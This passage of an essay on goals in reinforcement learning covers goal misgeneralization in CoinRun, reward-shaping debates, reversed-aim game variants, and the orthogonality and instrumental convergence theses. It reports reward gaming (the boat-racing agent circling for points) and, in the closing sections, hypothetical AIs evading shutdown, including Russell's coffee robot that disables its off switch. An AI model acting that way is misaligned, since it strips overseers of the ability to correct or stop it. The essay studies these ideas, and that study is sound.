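π(d) ∝ exp(β·U(d))

where U(d) is how much action d achieves on average and β is the level of skill that fits best. Suppose another mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. With U at 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, the best β is log 2, which predicts exactly 80%. The average log probability of the mouse's actions is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guesses, so its goal-directedness is 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for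 a choice between two actions.

Multiplying the rewards by a hundred does not change the score. This fits the distinction between reward and goal, because a program that gets +100 for a win has the same goal as one that gets +1. A program that lost every game on purpose would score as high as one that won every game, because the two records are equally unlikely to happen by accident.

MacDermott and colleagues also prove that a system's score is zero for any outcome it can't affect. AlphaZero's moves normally don't affect whether it is switched off, so its score for staying on is zero. But if its operator switched it off after every loss, its moves would affect this, and a program that kept winning would also get a positive score for staying on, even though it played exactly as before. To tell the two goals apart, we would need a case where winning and staying on conflict, as with points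 and winning in Go.

The philosopher Patrick Butlin sets a less demanding standard for learning systems, arguing that artificial reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency and that those which search ahead with a model can act for reasons. The latter would include AlphaZero. By the looser definition used so far, a system's goal is whatever its behaviour keeps steering towards. AlphaZero has the goal of winning in this sense as long as only the position changes, but largely loses it if the rules change. None of these accounts requires the system to feel anything.

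### The coin at the end of the level

AlphaZero's goal matches its reward, but the goals of trained programs don't always do so. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a program on the video game CoinRun. The game's character starts at the left of a level, avoids obstacles and enemies, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. A computer generated the levels, so the program couldn't succeed by memorising a few routes.

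The researchers then put the coin in random places. The program still got past the obstacles, but it usually ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level. Its skill had carried over to the new levels, but its goal differed from the one its designers intended.

The reward could not have prevented this, because "ten points for the coin" and "ten points for the right-hand end" give the same number on every training level. Which goal the program learns therefore depends on what its network picks up more easily, presumably a direction rather than the look of a small object. The error became much less common when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which spreading the coins over the last 20% of the level was enough for the program to find them anywhere.

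Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) measured how little the coin affected a trained program's behaviour in *CoinRun*. After training on 100,000 levels, the program collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A simple program that only ever moved right, switching at random between running, jumping and moving down, collected it in 55.50%. The small difference could come entirely from avoiding monsters and holes. In one level, the trained program kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. Armstrong and colleagues were promoting a proprietary remedy, which proposes two possible rewards and lets a person pick the right one. The remedy raised the success rate to 71.70%, so one bit of human advice supplied some of the information the original reward lacked.

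The program that runs right gets to the end of unfamiliar levels with different obstacles, which it couldn't do by repeating a fixed sequence of actions out of habit. Langosco and colleagues also used Orseau's formula in a small maze to distinguish a wrong goal from a lack of skill. From any starting point, one simulated program reliably walked to where the goal had been in training. Its path was about 8 million times more probable under the agent description than under the device description. Another program followed a single route and moved at random elsewhere, and the formula gave it only a 7% probability of being an agent. KataGo's failure with rings is also a lack of skill, since KataGo misjudges the position while still trying to win.

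Even a program with a clear goal may not represent it in one place. The CoinRun program had an *actor*, which chose the actions, and a *critic*, which estimated values to help train the actor. The critic gave its highest values to screens near the end wall, and across 950 test images, whether a coin was visible made no noticeable difference to those values. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall passable. If the actor valued the wall as the critic did, it should have stopped there, but it went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall. The actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value the wall, but neither had learned to value the coin.

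A useful step can also become a goal in its own right. In another game, the program earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was sensible. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the program still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless.

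Langosco and colleagues compare this with evolution, which favours people who leave descendants. But people care more about food and love than about how many descendants they have. If the comparison is fair, human motives are an example of goals that differ from the measure that shaped them.

### Whether a program aims at its reward

In his essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that reward in reinforcement learning is better understood as a tool that shapes the program, like a chisel. This differs from the common assumption that the trained program will try to get reward. After a reward, the training procedure strengthens whatever computations led to it. These computations might concern coins, walls or keys, and need not include any idea of reward.

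CoinRun fits this description well. Nothing in that program compares possible futures by the points they would bring. The obvious counterexample is a program that does make such comparisons, as MuZero does in Atari games. In the search that Schrittwieser and colleagues describe, the total for a path is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏv

where each r is a predicted reward and v is the predicted value after k steps. With γ at 0.997, a path with predicted rewards of 0 and 10 and a final value of 50 gets 0 + 9.97 + 49.70 = 59.67. One with rewards of 10 and 0 and a final value of 45 gets 10 + 0 + 44.73 = 54.73. The search favours the first path because of the points it expects, so here reward is part of every decision as well as part of the training.

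MuZero still pursues predicted reward. If a game stopped awarding points for catching ghosts but looked the same, a MuZero with fixed weights would keep catching them. In board games, MuZero's search depends less directly on the reward than AlphaZero's does, because MuZero uses its network's value estimate even for finished games.

Turner's critics apply their objection to AlphaZero too. Unlimited search would replace the network's guesses with the true results of finished games, so on this view the network merely saves time. A defender of Turner can reply that real searches are short. In the opening, almost every value comes from the network, which has learned what tended to lead to wins. KataGo's defeats by the ring adversary show that even a very long search may not correct such values.

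The critics are right about the endgame and unlimited search, and Turner's argument remains strong for programs that don't predict rewards. But even AlphaZero, which does predict them, doesn't aim at the number recorded in its training files. If somebody altered those files during a match to count losses as wins, AlphaZero would still play to win, because its search doesn't read them.

### Curiosity and *Montezuma's Revenge*

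Curiosity is a harder case, because researchers have tried to build something like it into the reward. They usually do this because some tasks offer almost nothing else to learn from. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, MuZero scored 0, the model-free program R2D2 scored 2,061, and the human tester scored 4,753. When play began from positions that people had reached, MuZero averaged 57 points, compared with 25 for random play. A person who sees a key and a locked door can guess that the key opens the door. A program without that knowledge has to reach the key by trial and error, and every attempt scores 0 until it does.

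An *exploration bonus* is an extra reward for finding something new. One version adds 1/√N when the program visits a state for the Nth time, so the first visit adds 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. Another rewards surprise by adding 1 − P when an event happens that the program had given a probability of P. In 2018 researchers at OpenAI reported that a program with a bonus for hard-to-predict screens had beaten the average human score in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

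Such a bonus resembles curiosity, but it can fail in a way that human curiosity doesn't. Suppose we reward the program for surprise in the corridor with the coin and the random lamp. It receives 0.5 at every step, whether or not the lamp changes and however long it has been watching, whereas a person would soon get bored.

*Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence* (Lintunen, Ady and colleagues, 2025) examines more refined rewards of this kind. It starts from self-determination theory, a psychological theory in which people have a basic need to feel competent. Earlier research had found that "competence" has four different meanings in the theory, and the paper matches each with rewards from reinforcement learning. The table gives one example for each meaning.

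| Part of the need for competence | Reward that resembles it |
|---|---|
| Seeing that one's actions have effects | The size of the change in the program's observations, divided by √N for the new state |
| Using a skill | How easily the program can tell from its situation which of its skills it is using |
| Doing well at a task | Closeness to a target that the program has set itself |
| Getting better | The recent change in the program's success rate |

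The first of these solves the lamp problem by measuring change only in features that the program can influence. The last solves it because the program can't get better at predicting a random lamp.

CURIOUS, a system from 2019 that controls a robot arm, uses the change in success rate to choose what to practise. With N kinds of task, it picks task i with probability

p(i) = ε/N + (1 − ε)·|LPᵢ| / Σ|LP|

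where LP, for learning progress, is how fast the success rate is changing, and ε keeps every task in play. Suppose there are four tasks and ε is 0.2. The arm always succeeds at the first and always fails at the second. At the third its success rate has risen by 20 percentage points, and at the fourth it has fallen by 10. The system practises the first two 5% of the time each, the third 58% and the fourth 32%. It avoids what is too easy or too hard, and returns to a skill that it is losing, much as a sensible music student might.

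Lintunen and colleagues note that researchers have studied learning progress in both people and machines, and that it may help explain how people choose what to do. If "motive" meant only whatever makes a learner seek out new things without external reward, CURIOUS would have one.

But an exploration bonus is only a reward, and the CoinRun result is a reason not to assume that a reward produces the matching goal, let alone the matching state of mind. A program rewarded for novelty might learn only to go through doors. Human curiosity also competes with hunger, tiredness and embarrassment, and is often about a particular question the person wants to answer. The designers of a program with an exploration bonus usually decide what can earn it. In one early system that Lintunen and colleagues discuss, the program earned a reward for surprise only for events the programmers had listed in advance,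 such as switching on a light or ringing a bell.

Lintunen and colleagues want to use the formulas to make a vague psychological theory more precise. They don't claim that these programs have human needs, and they warn that much of the current research on such rewards isn't aimed at understanding the human mind.

AlphaZero reached superhuman play without an exploration bonus in its reward. Its search still favours moves it has seldom tried, using a formula much like the novelty bonuses added to some programs' rewards. The formula only divides computing time among the branches of a search tree, so people don't usually call it curiosity. A similar formula in a program's reward is not, by itself, much better evidence of a motive.

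## Whether ability depends on the reward used in training

A programmer can reverse AlphaZero's reward by scoring losses as +1 and wins as −1. How much ability would survive depends on the part of the system. The *learning algorithm*, which is the procedure of search, self-play and weight adjustment, exists before training starts and is the easiest part to separate from a particular reward. The *trained policy*, which is what the finished network tends to play, is the hardest. The *learned model*, which predicts what follows an action in programs such as MuZero, can be easy or hard to separate, depending on what it learned to predict.

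### The same algorithm under other rules

In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues trained AlphaZero from scratch on each of nine chess variants, using the same settings each time. They wanted to learn which rule changes would make chess more interesting, and Kramnik, one of the team, judged the resulting games.

Most of the variants change how pieces move. In Torpedo chess, a pawn can advance two squares from anywhere on the board, and in Pawn-sideways chess, it can also step left or right. One variant, "Stalemate=win", changes only the result of a stalemate, in which the player to move has no legal move but isn't in check. Stalemate is a draw in ordinary chess, but in this variant the player who forces it wins.

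To estimate what the pieces are worth in each variant, Tomašev and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts the result of a game from the difference in the number of each piece. They used 10,000 fast games per variant. The values are in pawns:

| Variant | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical chess | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
| Stalemate=win | 2.95 | 3.13 | 4.76 | 8.96 |
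| Torpedo | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Pawn-sideways | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

The piece values for classical chess are close to the ones in chess books. In the other variants, AlphaZero adjusted to the new rules without human advice. Pawns are worth more when they are more mobile, so every other piece is worth fewer pawns. Pawns also gain a little value in Stalemate=win, presumably because in classical chess stalemate often saves a player who is only a pawn behind in the endgame.

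Counting stalemate as a win changed the openings much less than letting pawns move sideways did. A typical classical opening of 20 moves, ten by each side, is about 13 times less likely under the Stalemate=win network than under the classical one, but about 30 billion times less likely under the Pawn-sideways network. The smaller difference could be due to chance, since separate training runs on ordinary chess can also settle on different openings.

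AlphaZero played for whatever result was rewarded. In the Stalemate=win variant, it won 37.2% of the decisive games by stalemate, often when it could have given checkmate instead, because both earned +1. In a variant that lets players capture their own pieces, it occasionally took its own queen in a position it was winning anyway.

These programs had no established opponents, so nobody knows exactly how strong they are. Tomašev and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that the programs are about as strong as the classical version, since most of the rule changes are small. None of the variants reverses the aim of the game.

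In antichess, a player wins by losing every piece or having no legal move, and must capture whenever a capture is possible. *A Self-Trained Engine for a Chess-variant* (Algeskog, Erngård et al., 2024) describes a small AlphaZero-style program for this game, built by six students at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. Their best network trained for 20 hours on about 196,000 positions from its own games. In a tournament with 192 games per player, it scored 146 points, compared with 138.5 for the same search without a network. It beat level 2 of Fairy-Stockfish, a version of Stockfish for chess variants, but lost to level 3.

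The method therefore works to some extent with the aim reversed, but this program is far from superhuman. Its training was tiny compared with AlphaZero's 44 million games of chess, so its weakness is little evidence of the method's limits.

MultiAra is a stronger example, though it started from human games. It has a separate network for each variant on Lichess, according to *Release of MultiAra and Working With CrazyAra Engines*, an announcement on the site. One variant is Horde, where White has only pawns and Black wins by capturing them all. MultiAra's first release was about 350 Elo points stronger than the next-best Horde engine.

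Antichess also shows that a program can be competent without learning from rewards. In *Losing Chess*, Watkins completed a proof that White can always win after moving the king's pawn one square. His program found the winning replies by searching.

### Reversing the aim of a trained network

It might seem that a network trained to win could learn to lose if someone simply reversed the sign of its values. The noughts and crosses position from the beginning shows why this fails. X could win on 3, block O on 6, or play the useless square 9. Suppose that completing a line now loses the game, and that both players choose their best moves:

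| X's move | Value in the ordinary game | The same value with its sign reversed | Correct value in the reversed game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 9 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

In the ordinary game, X's move to 6 leads to a draw because O blocks on 3. In the reversed game, O plays 9 instead, and X has to complete a line on the last empty square. The move's value from the ordinary game no longer applies, because it depended on O trying to stop X from completing lines.

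In *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*, Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021) tested trained networks on a game with the winning condition reversed. In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect two opposite edges. In Misère Hex, the player who makes a connection loses. The researchers trained AlphaZero-style networks for 20 hours on each game, then tested them on the other without further training.

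A network trained on ordinary Hex lost all 300 games of Misère Hex against a network trained for it. Networks trained on four other sizes of Hex board did just as badly, and the Misère network won no games of ordinary Hex. The search used the new game's rules, including to score finished games, and ran 800 simulations per move. This did not make up for its reliance on a network trained for a different game to guide it and judge unfinished positions.

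The same network did much better when the board changed but the aim stayed the same. After training on an 11 by 11 board, it won every game on a 13 by 13 board against a network trained on that larger size, partly because training runs faster on smaller boards. But a trained network can also fail when the aim stays the same. In Breakthrough, a race to the far side of the board, networks moved from square boards to hexagonal ones won less than 3% of their games.

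Soemers and colleagues then gave the transferred networks another 20 hours of training on the new game. The network that had first learned Hex on the 11 by 11 board won 98.33% of its Misère Hex games against a network trained only on Misère Hex. It had trained for twice as long in total, but half of that time was spent on Hex, which has the opposite aim, and this evidently helped. Recognising which stones are connected is presumably useful both for making a connection and for avoiding one.

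Other starting points were less useful. A network from the 19 by 19 board won only 3.33% of its games after the extra training, so its earlier training had made it worse. The Misère network, retrained on ordinary Hex, won 45.33%, which suggests that its first 20 hours of training had given it no advantage. A trained network can contain knowledge that is useful for another aim, but it usually needs retraining to use it, and sometimes the earlier training hinders it.

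### When the lamp matters

AlphaZero's model is the rules of the game, so it stays the same however the reward changes. MuZero has to learn its model, and what it learns depends on the reward.

In the corridor from the section on learned models, a program walks towards a coin on square 5 while a lamp goes on and off at random. A value-equivalent model can ignore the lamp, because the lamp doesn't affect the reward. Suppose instead that the coin gives a reward of 1 only if the lamp is on when the program steps onto it, and the task ends either way.

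On square 4 with the lamp on, the program should take the coin. With the lamp off, it should step back to square 3 and return, in the hope that the lamp will be on by then. If W is the average value of arriving on square 4, and the discount is again 0.9, then

W = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9² × W

which gives W = 0.84. A program whose model has no lamp can't tell the two situations apart. The best it can do is to walk straight to the coin, which is worth 0.5 on average from square 4.

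A model that predicts the whole scene includes the lamp, so a program could use the model to plan as soon as the program received the new reward. The model can't predict whether the lamp will be on, but it can represent both possibilities.

MuZero's hidden state might still happen to include information about the lamp. But earning the new reward requires stepping back from the coin, which the old program hardly ever did. He and colleagues found that MuZero's model is least accurate about unfamiliar behaviour. Its value and policy predictions would also be out of date. MuZero could learn the new task by training again, since the algorithm works with either reward.

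Researchers can make ability depend less on the reward by training the model to predict other things as well. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021) added such targets to MuZero, which improved its performance on unfamiliar levels of the ProcGen games. The benefits were less consistent in a set of simulated robot tasks, where the task itself changed. *Investigating the role of model-based learning in exploration and transfer* (2023) used a similar version of MuZero, whose model also predicts its own later hidden states, to study how well pre-trained agents learn new tasks.

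### Learning first and receiving the aim later

*Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020) goes further and removes the task's reward from the first stage of training. Its program, Plan2Explore, learns a model of its surroundings from images while it looks for situations that the model can't yet predict well. It is rewarded for this search with a form of curiosity bonus, which contains no information about the later tasks. When the researchers supply a task, the program practises inside the model and then performs the task without having tried it in the real environment.

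One test used a simulated two-legged "cheetah" to compare Plan2Explore with Dreamer, a program that also learns a model from images. Dreamer collected experience only while learning to run forward. The researchers then tested both programs on running backward, flipping forward and flipping backward. Dreamer did about as badly as random exploration on all three new tasks, while Plan2Explore did well on all three.

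Dreamer's model, unlike MuZero's, is trained to reconstruct the images, so its training objective covers everything in them. But its training data was limited, because it came mostly from attempts to run forward. A reward can therefore narrow a model in two ways, by determining what it is trained to predict and what data it is trained on.

Practising inside a model still takes time. Research on *zero-shot reinforcement learning* tries to remove this step too, so that a program can act on a new reward immediately. *World Value Functions* (2022) gives a simple case. Suppose a program in a corridor loses 0.1 for every step and can stop on any square to collect the reward there. It first learns how much it loses by going from each square to every other square, and these losses stay the same when the rewards change. Starting from square 2, it loses 0.3 by going right to square 5 and 0.1 by going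 left to square 1. If stopping on square 5 earns 1 and stopping on square 1 earns 0.7, the totals are 0.7 and 0.6, so the program goes right. If the reward on square 1 rises to 0.9, its total becomes 0.8 and the program goes left, without retraining.

The paper proves that this works for all tasks that share the same dynamics and differ only in their rewards for final outcomes. The proof doesn't cover rewards that build up along the way, such as one for every second a robot stays upright.

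The *forward-backward* method, which Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier introduced in 2021, handles those too. It relies on the fact that, for a fixed policy, the value of an action is a sum over future states:

Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, x)·r(x)

Here r(x) is the reward in state x, and M is the expected number of visits to x after taking action a in state s, with later visits discounted. M doesn't depend on the reward, but the best policy does, so the method trains a family of policies, each with its own list of numbers, z. A new reward determines a z, and the program follows the matching policy. Because z has a limited length, the program can't represent every possible reward accurately. If training has merged situations that differ only in whether a lamp is on, the program can't tell them apart even when given a reward that depends on the lamp.

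Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to a simulated human body in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*. A user can give their system a reward, a pose to reach or a movement to copy, and it responds without further training. A body can move in too many ways for the system to prepare for all of them, so they also trained it on recordings of human movement, which steer it towards the movements people are likely to want. Later in 2025, *BFM-Zero* extended the approach to a real humanoid robot.

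V-JEPA 2, a system from Meta, separates learning from aims even more clearly, because neither stage of its training used a reward. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) first trained it on more than a million hours of internet video to predict abstract summaries of a video's missing parts, rather than their pixels. They then trained a second part on less than 62 hours of robot video to predict how a robot arm's actions change the scene.

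A person gives the robot a task by supplying a picture of the desired result. The system tries many sequences of actions in its model, chooses the one whose predicted outcome is closest to the picture, carries out the first action, and plans again. It picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65–80% of attempts, in two laboratories that had contributed no training data. For these tasks, people also supplied pictures of intermediate steps, so the robot didn't have to work out the whole plan. A picture can show where a cup should end up, but not that the robot should move it gently.

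These systems show that a planner can learn much of what it needs without training on the reward for its eventual task. They are much less reliable at their tasks than AlphaZero is at chess, so they don't show that a model learned this way can support superhuman planning. A program trained for many possible aims also has to learn details that a program trained for one aim can ignore.

### "Reward is enough"

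David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, made a much broader claim about reward with Satinder Singh and two other colleagues in *Reward Is Enough* (2021). They propose that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. Perception, language and social skills would then develop because an agent in a rich environment needs them to get more reward. One of their examples is AlphaZero, which learned openings, tactics and endgames by trying to win, whereas earlier Go programmers had worked on each separately.

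"Reward is Enough" doesn't claim that intelligence needs a particular reward. Its example is an agent that earns +1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, the agent might have to learn to recognise pebbles, understand tides, use vehicles and persuade people to help. If this is right, very different rewards could produce many of the same abilities.

The chess variants fit this view, and so does the usefulness of Hex training for Misère Hex. But reward produces broad knowledge only where the environment makes broad knowledge useful. In the corridor, learning about the lamp doesn't help a program rewarded only for the coin. Almost any knowledge might be useful in the pebble collector's environment, but not in a chess program's.

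"Reward Is Enough" claims that reward is sufficient, not that it is necessary, so V-JEPA 2 is not a counterexample even though it learned without reward. The paper also points out that prediction alone doesn't determine what an agent should do. This is consistent with V-JEPA 2, which doesn't use its model to plan until someone supplies a picture of the goal. Its planner then uses closeness to that picture much like a reward.

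Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) reply in *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough* that a single number is a poor way to represent several aims. Suppose three policies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on speed and safety. Someone who wants both to be acceptable may prefer the third. But no weighted average of the two scores will select it, because one of the other policies always gets at least 5 and the third gets 4. A designer could avoid this by rewarding the lower of the two final scores, so the example doesn't prove that a single number can't work.

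Their more practical argument is that an agent with separate predictions for each aim can adjust quickly when people's priorities change, while one trained on a single combined reward has to learn again. Misère Hex and the corridor support this argument, since both show how much a trained system can lose when its reward changes.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some tasks can't be expressed by a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. Suppose a road has two stretches, and a driver may keep left on both or right on both but must not switch. Both permitted journeys should earn the highest possible total, T. Together, they include each choice on each stretch exactly once, and so do the two forbidden journeys, so each pair must earn 2T in total. Since neither forbidden journey can earn more than T, both earn exactly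 T, and the reward can't discourage switching.

The problem disappears if the situation includes a record of which side the driver used before. The proof therefore shows only that a given description of the world limits what a designer can express as a reward. The results in games don't test this limit, because winning is easy to express as a reward.

Herbert Roitblat, who wrote *Algorithms Are Not Enough* (2020), objects that reward can only select among the behaviours and representations a system already has, and doesn't explain where they come from. MuZero's score of 0 in *Montezuma's Revenge* supports the first claim, since a reward can't strengthen behaviour that never occurs. The second claim is too strong. People gave AlphaZero a search algorithm and the Sokoban network a suitable memory, but the Sokoban network's channels for planning routes developed during training on reward alone.

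The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021) that different parts of a capable system need different training signals. If one reward shaped everything, including what the system noticed, the system could learn to overlook signs of danger because noticing them is unpleasant. AlphaZero's design avoids such wishful thinking because training adjusts its value network to match actual game results, with no extra credit for predicting a win.

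## The argument that ability does not determine goals

AlphaZero's training method can produce a program that plays to win at chess or, under other rules, one that plays to lose all its pieces. This suggests that a system's ability doesn't determine its goals. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) defends a claim of this kind about all possible intelligent machines. He describes a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, on the other. He claims that nearly every point on the graph represents a machine that could exist in principle, and calls this the *orthogonality thesis* because the axes meet at right angles. His examples of final goals are deliberately odd, such as counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or making as many paperclips as possible.

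Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom can accept that, because the man could still be excellent at planning his life around the preference.

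In *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), Stuart Armstrong says the orthogonality thesis, "taken literally, is false". An agent that wants above all to be less intelligent won't stay intelligent for long, and a goal so complicated that it takes twenty years to check would cripple any agent. Armstrong sets such goals aside and argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal. He doesn't claim that a particular agent could swap one goal for another and stay as capable as before.

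One of his arguments concerns an *oracle*, a machine that only answers questions, but answers them extremely well. Suppose we connect it to a less capable machine with some goal G. The second machine asks the oracle what each possible action would lead to and picks the one that serves G best. Together they make a highly intelligent agent with goal G, so anyone who thinks that high intelligence only goes with certain goals has to say that nobody could build the oracle. The argument only works if the oracle knows about whatever G concerns. The rules of chess are enough to answer questions about any chess position, but MuZero's learned model may leave out whatever didn't affect its reward, so it would make a poor oracle for most other goals.

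### The argument from game-playing programs

AlphaZero and its relatives look like real examples of the thesis. The argument from them goes like this:

1. These programs are superhuman at their games.
2. No human motive went into them.
3. The same method could have given them a different aim.
4. So a program's level of ability doesn't determine its aim.
5. The same holds for general intelligence.

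The programs are superhuman under match conditions, despite KataGo's defeats by the ring trick. It is also fair to say that nobody built a human motive into them, though one might have developed during training.

The training method also works with the aim reversed, but a finished network generally has to be retrained to pursue the reversed aim. The first fact is enough for Armstrong's argument, since he claims only that a capable agent with the other aim could exist. It is not enough to show that a finished system could be given a better goal.

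Step 4 may be true merely by definition. We measure skill at chess by games won, so a program that aims to lose has no skill at chess, however reliably it loses. By this measure, the argument establishes only that for each game there could be a program that is good at it, which nobody doubts. The argument establishes more only if the same ability can serve different aims. People clearly have such abilities. For example, a grandmaster who lets a child win uses her understanding of chess to find bad moves that don't look deliberate. The evidence from programs is thinner, but earlier training on Hex helped one network learn Misère Hex, which has the opposite aim.

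AlphaZero went from random moves to superhuman play, and getting stronger never led it to play for anything other than the result. Armstrong repeats an online commentator's joking question about how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. But AlphaZero can't represent hunger and has no move that relieves it, so its failure to feed the hungry isn't evidence about what a machine would do if it understood hunger and could help.

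The step from games to general intelligence is the weakest in the argument, because a general intelligence could think about its own goal and about people, and no Go program has been able to do either.

### Two senses of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the usual case for AI as a threat to human survival uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that a superintelligent machine would escape our control is about *general* intelligence, which covers nearly everything human minds can do, while the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal is about *instrumental* intelligence, the skill of reaching a given goal. AlphaZero has instrumental intelligence at chess. An adult playing chess with a child can also question the goal of winning, and may decide that it matters more for both of them to enjoy the game. Müller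 and Cannon think that a machine able to question its task in this way could also question its final goal and revise it.

Müller and Cannon imagine "AlphaGo+++", a vastly improved Go program. Those who worry about AI expect it to realise that it can't win if somebody turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, but not that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary. They ask why a program that can work out that the off switch is relevant would stop before working out that its goal is open to question.

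In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that the program could certainly consider whether something matters more than Go. But to answer, it needs a standard for comparing goals, and its only standard is the number of games it wins. By that standard, giving up Go is nearly always a mistake. As an exception, he describes a more powerful machine that threatens to destroy every paperclip in sight unless a paperclip maker adopts a new goal, and promises it 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The paperclip maker would then change its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

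Häggström's reply works for an agent that judges everything by one final goal. People aren't obviously like that. They have many concerns and can criticise one in the light of the others, and Häggström leaves open whether they have final goals. Trained programs may not be like that either. In the CoinRun experiment, the part of the program that chose actions and the part that estimated values had learned different things. So Häggström shows that a general intelligence with a fixed, foolish goal is a coherent idea, which is all the orthogonality thesis needs. He doesn't show that a general intelligence produced by training would have such a goal.

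Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* reports the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. In support, Railton points to the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If he is right, a machine with high general intelligence would tend to be morally sensitive, and removing that sensitivity would damage the rest of its thinking. The orthogonality thesis could still be true, since it is only about what is possible, but it would be much less worrying.

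Dung answers that understanding morality is different from caring about it. A superintelligent machine might write better ethics papers than any philosopher and still have no interest in acting on them. Moral internalists hold that no one can sincerely judge an act to be wrong without feeling some motivation to avoid it. Dung thinks this doesn't imply that a machine which knew the moral truth would have to act on it, because internalism is a view about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. Dung does not find the view reassuring, because if a machine announced that killing is wrong and then killed everyone, an internalist would conclude only that it hadn't really made a moral judgement.

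He adds an argument from reinforcement learning that is much like the one from games. Researchers can train a system to do well on almost any reward function, provided rewards aren't too rare, and the system will pursue a pointless one just as competently. In a case OpenAI described in 2016, a program playing a boat-racing game learned to circle a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, because this scored more than finishing the race.

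Dung assumes here that the reward determines the goal, and the CoinRun program is a counterexample. But this doesn't undermine orthogonality, since the program's skill at getting past obstacles didn't correct its goal either. Dung himself points out a more serious gap, which is that nobody knows whether just any reward can produce the ability to handle a wide range of real-world tasks. Perhaps a system can gain that ability only by training among people, on rewards that depend on treating them well. Railton's suggestion would then be at least partly right, and we couldn't have learned that from results in Go.

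Even if the thesis is true, it is little help in predicting what goals intelligent machines will have. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that writers defend the modest claim that an intelligent machine with bad goals is possible, then proceed as if they had shown that hostile AI was likely. This is a fair criticism of some uses of the thesis, but Bostrom and Armstrong are both more careful. Armstrong says the thesis matters to AI designers mainly as a warning that they can't rely on intelligence to supply good goals.

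### Intelligence without a drive to dominate

Some people find the separation of intelligence from motives reassuring. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (*Scientific American*, 2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that we associate intelligence with the wish to dominate because of our evolutionary history. Intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain status and have offspring, and natural selection also gave them an instinct to survive. AI systems didn't evolve this way, so they don't need such an instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people choose.

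Zador and LeCun support this claim with examples of other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without a clear hierarchy, and female orangutans don't seek dominance, while males of both species sometimes fight over mates. They conclude that the urge to dominate is linked to testosterone more than to intelligence. The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a similar argument, most fully in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). In his view, being intelligent is different from wanting something, and people who fear power-hungry machines are projecting the traits of ambitious men onto intelligence.

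Many popular stories give machines humanlike motives. In *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don't)*, Boudry (2026) cites HAL in *2001*, Skynet in *The Terminator* and the android in *Ex Machina*, which all develop a humanlike drive to survive. AlphaZero, by contrast, easily beats its opponents without any sign of enjoying it.

Like Pinker, Bostrom warns in his paper against expecting "human-like drives and passions" in machines. The two disagree about whether a machine without such drives would leave us alone.

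### Survival as a means to an end

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems of almost any design would try to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers specifically prevented it. Bostrom developed this into the *instrumental convergence thesis*, which holds that some things are useful for almost any final goal, so agents with very different goals have reason to pursue them. His list includes staying in existence, keeping the same final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and gathering resources.

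Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", and Bostrom objects to the word because it suggests an inner urge. He points out that most people have good reasons to file a tax return, but nobody has a drive to do it.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee. Suppose it gets a reward of 1 for delivering the coffee, and there is a 10% chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. Its expected reward is 0.9 if it leaves the switch alone, and 1 if it can disable the switch without losing any reward. A robot that maximises expected reward will disable the switch, though it has no fear of death and no interest in power.

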